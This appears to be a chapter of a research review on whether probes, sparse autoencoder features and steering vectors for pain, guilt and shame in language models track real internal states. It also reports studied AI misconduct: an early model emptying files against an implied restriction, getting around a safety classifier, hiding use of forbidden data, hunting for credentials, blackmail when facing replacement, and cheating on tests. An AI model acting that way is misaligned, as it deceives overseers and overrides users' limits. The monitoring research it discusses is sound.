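Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, report a pain direction in 25 open-weight models. They wrote 100 sentences about physical pain, psychological pain such as grief, social pain such as humiliation, moral injury (being forced to act against one's values), and cognitive pain such as repeated failure. Another 100 comparison sentences covered fear, other negative emotions (mainly anger and disgust), bad events in the world, harmless bodily sensations and neutral facts. The direction is the average activation on the pain sentences minus the average on the comparison sentences, with the main components of the comparison activations removed. In a version of the dataset written in natural language, this direction separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.93 to 1.00.

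To show that the direction is more than unpleasantness, they measured its cosine with directions for fear and for other negative emotions. Then they repeated the measurement with different comparison sets:

| Subtracted average | Pain and fear | Pain and other negative emotions |
|---|---|---|
| All comparison sentences for pain, neutral sentences for the others | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Neutral sentences for every direction | 0.58 | 0.77 |
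| All comparison sentences for every direction | 0.08 | 0.14 |

Pain appears to have little to do with other negative emotions in the first row, but to overlap heavily with them in the second. Tagliabue and colleagues explain that the low values result from the method, because subtracting sentences about fear and anger removes what pain shares with them.

However, none of the comparison categories covers guilt or shame, while two of the five pain categories are about humiliation, exclusion and acting against one's values. So the subtraction does not remove what the sentences in those two categories share with shame and guilt. The direction's top tokens include "hurt" and "pain", but also "shame", "guilt" and "worthless".

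In a November 2026 paper, Ferrara added the direction to Llama 3.1 8B while the model completed ten neutral prompts that ended in "I feel:". He then counted the completions that contained words for physical pain (such as "ache" and "throb") or for negative self-evaluation (such as "guilty", "ashamed", "stupid" and "worthless").

Without steering, no completion contained a self-evaluation word. Steering with the pain direction produced such words in 3 of 10 completions at the lowest strength, 9 at the middle strength and all 10 at the highest. A sadness direction produced them in 6 of 10 at the highest strength, while fear and a random direction never produced them in more than one. None of the 160 completions contained words for physical pain. Ferrara concludes that the pain direction makes the model's text self-deprecating rather than descriptive of pain.

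The counts overstate how self-deprecating the text is. In 5 of the 9 matches at the middle strength and 6 of the 10 at the highest, the words appeared in lists that the model wrote, such as "a) Guilty b) Happy", which aren't self-condemnation. Excluding the lists leaves four matches at each of these strengths, compared with zero without steering, but with only ten prompts the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The zero for physical pain is also less conclusive than it seems, because at most 40 of the 160 completions had the pain direction added.

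Tagliabue and colleagues had already found much the same pattern in a larger experiment. They steered all 25 models on 50 neutral prompts and found almost no bodily language. "Pain" or "hurt" appeared in 9.9% of the texts from instruction-trained models and 0.8% of those from base models, while many texts described the writer as a failure or worthless. The pattern also held for a second version of the direction, built from rigid sentence templates, even though its top tokens include "burning" and "excruciating". A direction's top tokens can therefore be a poor guide to what a model writes when steered with it.

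The dispute is mostly about what to call the direction. Tagliabue and colleagues define pain broadly enough to include grief and humiliation, so they count worthlessness as an expression of it. When they tested the direction on conversations, it scored highest when a user manipulated, rejected or insulted the model. It scored lowest of all 21 categories, below casual chat, when a user described a migraine or a broken arm. They take this as a sign that the direction concerns harm to the model itself. These scores would also fit a direction for humiliation, since gaslighting, rejection and insults would probably humiliate a person.

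Several results support their view that the direction represents more than general unpleasantness. Ferrara found that sentences about the speaker's own pain scored about twice as far above their comparison sentences as the same sentences about somebody else. He also repeated a test in which a finetuned Qwen2.5-32B chooses between deleting a user's photographs and turning on a lamp. The model chose deletion in 83% of trials with the pain direction and 16% with the sadness direction, close to the original results of 83% and 10%.

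Neither paper compares the pain direction with a guilt or shame direction, so neither can show whether "pain" is a better name than "shame". The steered text fits shame at least as well. Of the twelve expressions on Ferrara's self-evaluation list, only "guilt" and "guilty" name guilt, while "worthless", "useless" and "stupid" condemn the whole person. A guilt direction could be misnamed in the same way. If steering with it makes a model write "I am worthless" more often than "I shouldn't have done that", the direction is probably closer to shame. Checking this requires counting words that condemn an act separately from words that condemn the self, and leaving out any lists.

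### Who is responsible, and other judgements

Appraisal theory describes differences between emotions that valence misses. It holds that emotions depend on how a person judges a situation: how pleasant, certain and fair it is, who controls it, who is responsible for it and how much effort it will take. Fear goes with uncertainty, and anger with a wrong that someone else is responsible for. Guilt and shame both go with being responsible oneself, but so does pride, which is pleasant. Neither valence nor responsibility alone is therefore enough to identify guilt.

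Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, looked for such appraisals inside models from several families. They found that the representations used to infer emotions are concentrated in particular parts of the network. When they changed the activations that represent specific appraisals, the models' outputs shifted in the directions that the theory and common sense predict. The theory predicts that strengthening "I am responsible" in an unpleasant situation should move a model's answer from anger or sadness towards guilt, but also towards shame, so even a clear success would not show that the model separates the two.

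*Too Categorical to be Human* (2026), a study from Pennsylvania State University, compares how people and language models judge 270 everyday scenarios for 15 emotions, including 18 for guilt and 18 for shame. Each prompt asks the reader to imagine the situation and names the emotion felt. Seventy-two Americans and eight language models answered 17 questions about the scenarios, such as how far they felt able to influence what was happening. The researchers then trained classifiers to distinguish the emotions using only these ratings.

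| Classification from ratings | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Two emotions at a time (balanced accuracy, average over pairs) | 0.76 | 0.94–0.97 |
| All 15 emotions (F1) | 0.26 | 0.63–0.80 |

Models separated every pair of emotions, including guilt and shame, better than people did. This result is about models' ratings, not their activations, but it matters for probes trained on stories that models write. If a model gives every guilty character much the same judgements, guilt and shame will be easier to separate in its stories than in people's accounts of their own lives.

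Naming the emotion in the prompt helped the models, which could then give the typical ratings for that word. Without the name, they attributed a different emotion to the scenario 47% of the time on average. Their ratings still separated the emotions more sharply than the ratings of people who had seen the name. Some of the overlap between emotions in the human ratings could come from noise, since each scenario averaged fewer than four human ratings per question. However, the researchers report that their results hold after controlling for this noise.

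The 17 questions are also a weak test of the distinction between guilt and shame. None is about whether the person condemns what they did or who they are. The closest are perhaps the questions about shutting out the cause of the feeling and those about being able to influence the situation. The former might apply to an ashamed person who wants to hide, and the latter to a guilty person who can still apologise.

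### How well people separate the two in writing

A probe can't learn a distinction from the labels if the writers didn't make it. Psychologists have tested whether people can produce guilt and shame separately, because they need a way to induce one without the other. In *Can Autobiographical Writing Tasks Effectively Induce Discrete Shame and Guilt?* (Shivaji and Fergus, 2024), American undergraduates spent ten minutes on an online writing task. The task was designed to induce shame in 121 of them and guilt in 125, and a control group of 125 did a neutral task. Afterwards they rated how well statements such as "I feel small" described their current feelings.

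Both emotional tasks raised guilt and shame above the control group's level, with no difference between the two tasks. The prompts came from earlier Italian studies and, besides naming the emotion, included the textbook distinctions between guilt and shame. For example, one asked about a time when "you felt so bad about yourself" and wanted to hide.

Those Italian studies, published in 2014 and 2018, induced the two emotions separately. They tested Italian students in person, and their researchers suspected that an experimenter returning to the room had strengthened the emotions. A 2007 study by de Hooge and colleagues also found the expected difference, but it asked people to rate the event they had described, not how they felt after writing. Shivaji and Fergus had more than twice as many people per group as they needed to detect a medium-sized effect, so a large difference is unlikely,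 but they could have missed a small one.

The result describes how people felt after writing, and the texts may differ more than the feelings do. A person could describe harming a friend, which readers would label as guilt, and finish the task feeling ashamed. Still, many of the recalled events labelled "guilt" in ISEAR and crowd-enVENT probably involved shame as well.

This limits the score that even a perfect probe could reach. Suppose that 40% of the texts under each label express guilt and shame equally, and the rest express only the labelled emotion. The probe would classify the clear texts correctly and could only guess on the mixed ones, so its accuracy would be 60% + 20% = 80%. Its AUROC would be 0.92, because it would have to guess only on pairs in which both texts are mixed (16% of all pairs). A lower score from a real probe could therefore be due to the labels as well as the model.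 Several readers could sort the texts to estimate the limit, and mixed texts could be given both labels.

### A pair that differs only in what is condemned

The clinic stories about Nadia keep the setting constant but change what happens. A stricter test also keeps the event constant and changes only whether the character condemns the act or himself:

> *Act.* At dinner Daniel told everyone why his sister had lost her job. She put down her fork and went upstairs. "I did a cruel thing," he thought. He washed the plates and turned off the light.

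> *Self.* At dinner Daniel told everyone why his sister had lost her job. She put down her fork and went upstairs. "I am a cruel man," he thought. He washed the plates and turned off the light.

The two versions differ in two words and have the same length, harm, adjective and final sentence. A direction that separates guilt from shame should score the first version higher on that final sentence. With 40 such pairs, each about a different event, the direction would need to do this in at least 27 pairs to be significantly better than chance at the usual 5% level.

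A word count could also separate the pairs if "thing" always appears with guilt and "man" with shame. The pairs should therefore vary the wording, for example with "That was cowardly" against "I'm a coward", and none of these phrases should appear in the training texts. The direction might also detect whether a thought judges an act or a person, without detecting either emotion. To test this, the researcher can write pairs in which Daniel has helped his sister and thinks "I did a kind thing" or "I am a kind man". If the scores differ just as much for these pairs, the direction has little to do with guilt or shame. Pairs in which the sister thinks "He did a cruel thing" or "He is a cruel man" would show whether the scores depend on who is condemning whom.

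The pair tests only Helen Block Lewis's distinction between acts and selves. Miceli and Castelfranchi would say that Daniel can feel guilty in both versions, since he is responsible for harm in both. Readers who don't know the purpose of the test should therefore rate each version for guilt and for shame. If they give both versions the same ratings, equal probe scores are not an error.

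## Reading and steering the directions in a model's own behaviour

So far, any guilt in the test texts has belonged to a person, such as Nadia or Daniel. Researchers also apply these directions to text that a model writes itself, for example during a programming task, to find out whether the model represents its own action as wrong. They can't check the probe in the usual way here. Readers can agree that Daniel condemns what he did at dinner, but they have no comparable evidence about a model that has just overwritten somebody's files.

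The text also differs from the stories used to find the direction. Commands and error messages may raise or lower the guilt score whatever the model is doing, just as natural documents can score differently from stories. Training can also shift the scores. Sofroniew and colleagues compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with its base version, before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. At the colon before the reply, the trained version scored higher on "brooding", "gloomy" and "vulnerable", and lower on "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes were slightly larger for distressing prompts than for neutral ones, but the two sets of changes had a correlation of 0.90 across emotions. A trained model can therefore score higher on "gloomy" for almost any prompt. The fair comparison for a guilt score is the same model's score on a similar task in which it does nothing wrong.

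### Whose emotion the score reflects

A direction found in stories may also apply to the model's own behaviour, because developers train the model to write the replies of one character, an AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to an author writing about someone in a novel. The model may use the same directions for the assistant as for anyone else it writes about.

They tested this with dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, in which they assigned each speaker an emotion at random. For each emotion, they computed four vectors:

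| | On the human's words | On the assistant's words |
|---|---|---|
| The human's emotion | Current speaker | Other speaker |
| The assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Current speaker |

The two "current speaker" vectors were very similar, and so were the two "other speaker" vectors, but the two kinds were nearly at right angles. The results were much the same when the researchers renamed the speakers Person 1 and Person 2. So the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, regardless of which one is the assistant. The researchers found no vectors specific to the assistant, though they can't rule them out.

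Because vectors from stories resemble the current-speaker vectors, a guilt score that rises while the assistant is writing is more likely to concern the assistant than the user. But the assistant may be quoting someone or telling a story, and the vector doesn't separate the assistant's own guilt from a character's.

The similarities between the 171 emotions were much the same within each kind of vector, so "guilty" could have the same neighbours in both. A sensible-looking map of emotions is therefore no evidence that a vector tracks the intended speaker.

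### Scores that rise and fall with the text

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors in Claude mostly track the current phrase and the upcoming text. They found no sign of a lasting state comparable to the guilt a person may feel for days after doing something wrong.

In one of their examples, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been either "really hard" or "really good" lately. The rest of the message, about a big anniversary party, is identical in both versions. In late layers, the "happy" score differed most between the versions at "throwing", near the start of the party sentence. The difference stayed small through the rest of the message, then became large again at the colon before the reply.

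An assistant that seems guilty throughout a conversation may therefore be repeatedly retrieving the same information from earlier tokens, though the probes could also have missed a lasting state.

Averaging a guilt score over a long transcript can hide a brief episode. Suppose a model plans to break a rule in 20 tokens of a 2,000-token transcript, and its guilt score on those tokens is three standard deviations above normal. Those tokens raise the transcript's average by only 0.03 standard deviations. Sofroniew and colleagues ranked more than 6,000 transcripts by average score over the assistant's words, which suits emotions that last through a whole reply but could easily miss a brief episode. They also plotted the score token by token, which would show the episode but requires someone to read the plots.

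### The "guilt and shame" feature in Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, during training, an early version of the model had to delete files as part of a code change. Because of a bug, it had no deletion tool, so it emptied the files instead. While it considered this plan, a sparse autoencoder feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

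Emptying the files was a valid solution. Anthropic is concerned because the model ignored an implied restriction and internally represented doing so as morally wrong. Rewarding this behaviour could teach the model to ignore other restrictions too.

The company found the episode in five steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on activations from a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
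2. Use contrasting pairs of texts to find features for a list of concepts, including reward hacking (passing a test without doing the task), deception and distress. Add features that stood out in individual transcripts.
3. Periodically sample transcripts from training, and record the highest activation of each feature in each transcript.
4. Flag a transcript if this value is in the top 1% relative to a calibration set.
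5. Have a system based on Claude group the flagged transcripts, discard groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction, and look for concerning behaviour in the rest. People then review the most concerning groups.

Being flagged is weak evidence by itself. If Anthropic monitored 50 features and they were independent, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold. The later steps remove most of these transcripts, but they also select for episodes that look bad. Anthropic presents the result as an individual case study and does not report how often the guilt feature is active when the model does nothing wrong.

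The account also doesn't explain how the company chose the label. It shows the texts on which the feature is most active and the tokens it promotes, which researchers normally use to name a feature. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the card, identifies the feature as number 96,697 and describes it as active on terms like "dishonest". If those terms are typical, "condemning dishonesty" might be as good a name. The label also combines guilt and shame, so the reading can't show which fits better.

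### How a feature differs from a trained probe

A trained probe starts from labelled texts, while a sparse autoencoder starts without labels and approximately rebuilds each activation from a few of the directions it has learned:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a fixed offset, each d is a feature's direction, and each f is how active that feature is. Most f values are zero for any one token.

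In the most common design, a feature's activity is a projection minus a threshold, with negative results set to zero. A feature can therefore be off, unlike a probe score, which always has some value. The two activations in the first worked example projected to 2.0 and 0.8 on the guilt direction, so a feature with the same direction and a threshold of 1.5 would have activities of 0.5 and 0.

The two methods also fail differently. A probe may learn a cliché from the synthetic stories that supplied its labels. An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so labels can't bias them during training, but people can misname a feature afterwards. A feature may also represent only part of guilt, with the rest spread over several others. Researchers reintroduce labels when they use contrasting texts to choose which features to monitor. If the "distress" texts in Anthropic's pairs were also longer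 than their counterparts, for instance, the search could select a feature for length.

### Three explanations of a high score

The guilt feature could have been active because the model's reasoning mentioned wrongdoing, because the model was about to apologise or confess, or because it represented its own plan as wrong. Anthropic favours the last explanation, but one episode isn't enough to rule out the others.

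Vocabulary can account for much of an emotion score. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the Anthropic story procedure using static word vectors, which give each word the same numbers in every context. Averages of these vectors were enough to identify emotions in stories on new topics that never named the emotion. In Anthropic's example of a "desperate" story, a man faces arrest, has lost his job, and his wife has left him. The word "desperate" never appears, but many words that usually occur near it do. A model's notes about a "workaround" for a missing "permission" might raise a guilt score in the same way.

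Other episodes in the system card provide some evidence that words alone don't explain the activations. In one, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions flag into a script. The model planned to leave a place where the user could add the flag later. Features for evasion and secrecy became active as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned neither.

But this episode also suggests that such a feature can be active without the model judging its action to be wrong. Anthropic had trained another version of the model to describe activations in words, a method that can produce false details. Its descriptions suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the model getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The same could be true of the guilt feature and the emptied files.

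In another episode, a user told the model not to read database records that contained the answer to its task. The model wrote a search that was accidentally too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No concerning features were active while it wrote the search. Features for cheating became active once it had seen the answer, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when it widened its confidence interval to make the answer look less exact. This timing fits a representation of wrongdoing better than a general reaction to forbidden databases. But by then the model was discussing the problem in its reasoning, so the words it was writing could explain some of the activation.

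An experiment could separate the three explanations for guilt. The researcher gives the model one of two instructions, "You may rename the files but must not empty them" or "You may empty the files but must not rename them". These contain the same words. The researcher then inserts an identical plan to empty the files and compares the guilt scores on that plan. Other versions add a mention of dishonesty or a required apology:

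| Version | If the score reflects mentions of wrongdoing | If it reflects a coming apology | If the model represents its act as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emptying forbidden, reply limited to a command | Low | Low | High |
| Emptying allowed, with a note about another programmer's dishonesty | High | Low | Low |
| Emptying allowed, with a required apology for a delay | Low | High | Low |

In the first version, the reply must contain only a command, because a model that breaks a rule may well apologise for it. The test would need several wordings and tasks, since the score might depend on whether "not" comes directly before "empty".

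A high score only in the first version would not show whether the model represents the act as wrong or merely as forbidden. The working definition of guilt used here requires responsibility for something bad, and breaking a pointless rule may not count as bad. To test this, the researcher could add a version with no rule, in which the files are a colleague's only copy of her thesis.

### Steering as a causal test

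A guilt score that rises before a confession may be a by-product of whatever causes the confession. Steering tests for a causal role by changing the activation along the guilt direction and measuring whether confessions become more or less common. In its simplest form,

h′ = h + sLv

where h is the original activation, v is the direction with length one, L is the average length of activations at that layer, and s is the strength. If L is 50, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 2.5, and a strength of 0.5 adds one of length 25. A negative strength pushes the other way.

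A change in behaviour shows that the direction can influence the model, but not that the model normally uses it that way, because the added vector may be far larger than anything that occurs naturally. The test also needs the effect-matched random vectors described earlier.

Sofroniew and colleagues applied this test to Claude's preferences. They wrote 64 activities, eight in each of eight categories, and had Claude choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 ordered pairs. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping someone defraud elderly people 583.

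They then asked Claude how it would feel about each activity and measured how active the emotion vectors were on the words describing the activity. The Elo scores correlated with "blissful" activation at 0.71 and with "hostile" activation at −0.74.

For the causal test, they added an emotion vector to the words describing 32 of the activities and left the other 32 unchanged. At a strength of 0.5, the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had chosen an activity over another half the time, it would choose that activity about 77% of the time after a gain of 212 points and 15% after a loss of 303.

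They repeated this with 35 vectors. The more strongly an emotion's score had predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with that emotion's vector changed them in the same direction (correlation 0.85). This is good evidence that the vectors causally influence the model's choices.

The correlation is weaker evidence that each emotion has its own effect. Pleasant vectors raising preference and unpleasant ones lowering it could produce most of the correlation, in which case a single valence direction would account for it nearly as well. Steering on the words that describe an activity may also change how the model interprets the activity, a possibility the researchers examine in an appendix.

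The discussion of the experiment covers "blissful" and "hostile" individually, but not guilt or shame. If valence determines the effect, steering with a guilt vector should lower preference. Comparing guilt with fear and sadness vectors of equal valence would test whether guilt has an effect beyond being unpleasant.

### A replication with the sign reversed

Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using 205,200 stories and the same 64 activities. Much of the original study replicated. The vector for the intended emotion scored highest on nine of the twelve prompts that imply an emotion. Llama's preferences had a sensible order, from questions about itself and helpful tasks down to harmful ones. Emotion scores predicted these preferences about as well as in Claude, with correlations of 0.70 for "content" and −0.71 for "hostile".

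When Hong steered with 35 emotion vectors, only 3 changed preference in the expected direction. The correlation between an emotion's link to preference and its effect when steered was −0.962, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues had found 0.85.

| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Range of Elo scores | About 500 to 3000 | About 620 to 1310 |
| Change from a pleasant vector | +212 ("blissful") | −4.6 ("content") |
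| Change from "hostile" | −303 | +0.7 |
| Correlation across 35 vectors | 0.85 | −0.962 |

Hong attributes the reversal to Llama's safety training. In his account, a pleasant vector makes helpful activities more attractive but makes the unsafe and unpleasant ones, which are 12 of the 32 steered activities, much less attractive. He supports this with a smaller run on the same model that left out some of the harmful categories. Steering with "grateful" raised preference by 0.5 points in that run but lowered it by 4.5 in the full run. Average changes for each category would test his explanation more directly.

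The size of the changes is a bigger problem than their sign. On the usual Elo scale, a loss of 4.6 points lowers a 50% chance of being chosen to 49.3%. Llama's range of Elo scores is 3.6 times narrower than Claude's, which explains only part of the roughly fifty-fold difference in the effect. Hong steered at a single layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, while the original study used several middle layers. This could have affected the size and sign of the changes. He also doesn't compare the vectors with random ones, so it isn't clear that changes this small depend on emotion at all.

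The correlation of 0.962 isn't evidence that the relationship is more regular in Llama. Hong chose the 35 vectors with the strongest correlations with preference in either direction, and leaving out the middle of a range usually makes a correlation stronger. Sofroniew and colleagues instead chose vectors that covered the range from negative to positive correlations. Hong's list of emotions also includes "soothed", "repulsed" and "revolted", none of which is among Anthropic's 171.

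Hong discusses results for "content", "hostile" and "grateful", but not for guilt or shame. The two studies therefore don't show how a guilt vector would affect preferences, and the replication makes it hard to predict even whether the effect would be positive or negative.

### Detecting a behaviour and changing it

Preferences between two options are a long way from misconduct. Sofroniew and colleagues also steered an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a test where an assistant learns that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They measured how often it resorted to blackmail:

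| Vector | Strength | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Desperate | +0.05 | 72% |
| Desperate | −0.05 | 0% |
| Calm | +0.05 | 0% |
| Calm | −0.05 | 66% |

Valence can't explain all of this, because the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. The result closest to guilt came from steering away from nervousness, which increased blackmail and left the assistant expressing few of the moral reservations it usually voiced even when it blackmailed someone. A guilt vector might restrain the model in a similar way, but guilt and shame aren't among the six emotions whose effects on blackmail the researchers describe.

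Results from Mythos Preview make that prediction less certain. Anthropic took transcripts in which an early version had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete. It cut each transcript off just before that action and had the model continue. Steering with "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often, while steering with frustration and paranoia had the opposite effect. In Sonnet 4.5, steering with calm had reduced both blackmail and cheating on programming tests. Steering with similar emotions can therefore reduce one bad behaviour and increase another, although the two results come from different models.

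A direction that detects a behaviour well can also be a poor way to control it. In another Mythos Preview transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it didn't have, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Amplifying the feature made the search less common, and so did suppressing it. When Anthropic suppressed the feature, the model pursued the task by ordinary means. Amplifying it made the model more likely to stop, describe the task as unsafe and refuse.

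Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it. Weak steering would make the action more salient, while strong steering would trigger what the company calls a "guilt/refusal circuit". In some other settings, moderate steering did increase bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it.

The role of guilt in this explanation is a guess. The three emotion vectors closest to the feature were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". Disgust at an action could lead to refusal as easily as guilt could, and a model that refuses before acting has done nothing to feel guilty about. A researcher who steers with a guilt vector should therefore try several strengths in both directions, and count refusals, apologies and completed violations separately. A single measure of "bad behaviour" would hide the difference between a model that never considers the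 violation and one that considers it and refuses.

### What directions from emotion words leave out

All of the emotion vectors come from a list of human emotion words, and whatever leads a model to break a rule may not correspond to any of them. The 171 vectors sum to zero, so they span at most 170 dimensions, about 4% of the 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B. If the relevant activity lies mostly outside them, every emotion score could stay flat while the model does something dangerous, and a monitor that relied on these scores would miss it.

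The "unsafe and risky code" feature gives this objection some support. Its cosine similarity with the closest emotion vectors was 0.13, so each of them accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length, though all 171 together could account for more. Adding words to the list would help only if the missing concept has a name. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that they could have extracted many other concepts in the same way, and that emotions have no special status among them.

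An incomplete measure can still predict behaviour. The "blissful" score alone accounted for about half of the variation in Claude's preferences between activities. "Desperate" scores were higher on the versions of the blackmail prompt that led to blackmail most often. The scores can also reveal information that is missing from the text. On a set of impossible programming tests, increasing the steering strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 raised cheating from about 5% to 70%, and in one published example the model cheated without any visible sign of desperation.

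This reply justifies paying attention to high scores, but not being reassured by low ones. A low guilt score could mean that the model doesn't represent its act as wrong, or that it represents the act as wrong along a direction that the stories didn't reveal.

To measure how much the emotion scores leave out, a researcher could collect episodes in which a model breaks a rule and matched episodes in which it doesn't, then train probes to tell them apart. One probe would use only the guilt score, another all 171 emotion scores, and a third the full activations, and each would be tested on new kinds of task. A probe using scores on 170 random directions would show how much of the performance comes from the number of dimensions alone. If the probe on all the emotion scores reached an AUROC of 0.75 and the one on the full activations reached 0.95, the emotion scores would be leaving out much of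 the difference between the episodes, but the weaker probe could still help decide which transcripts people should read first.
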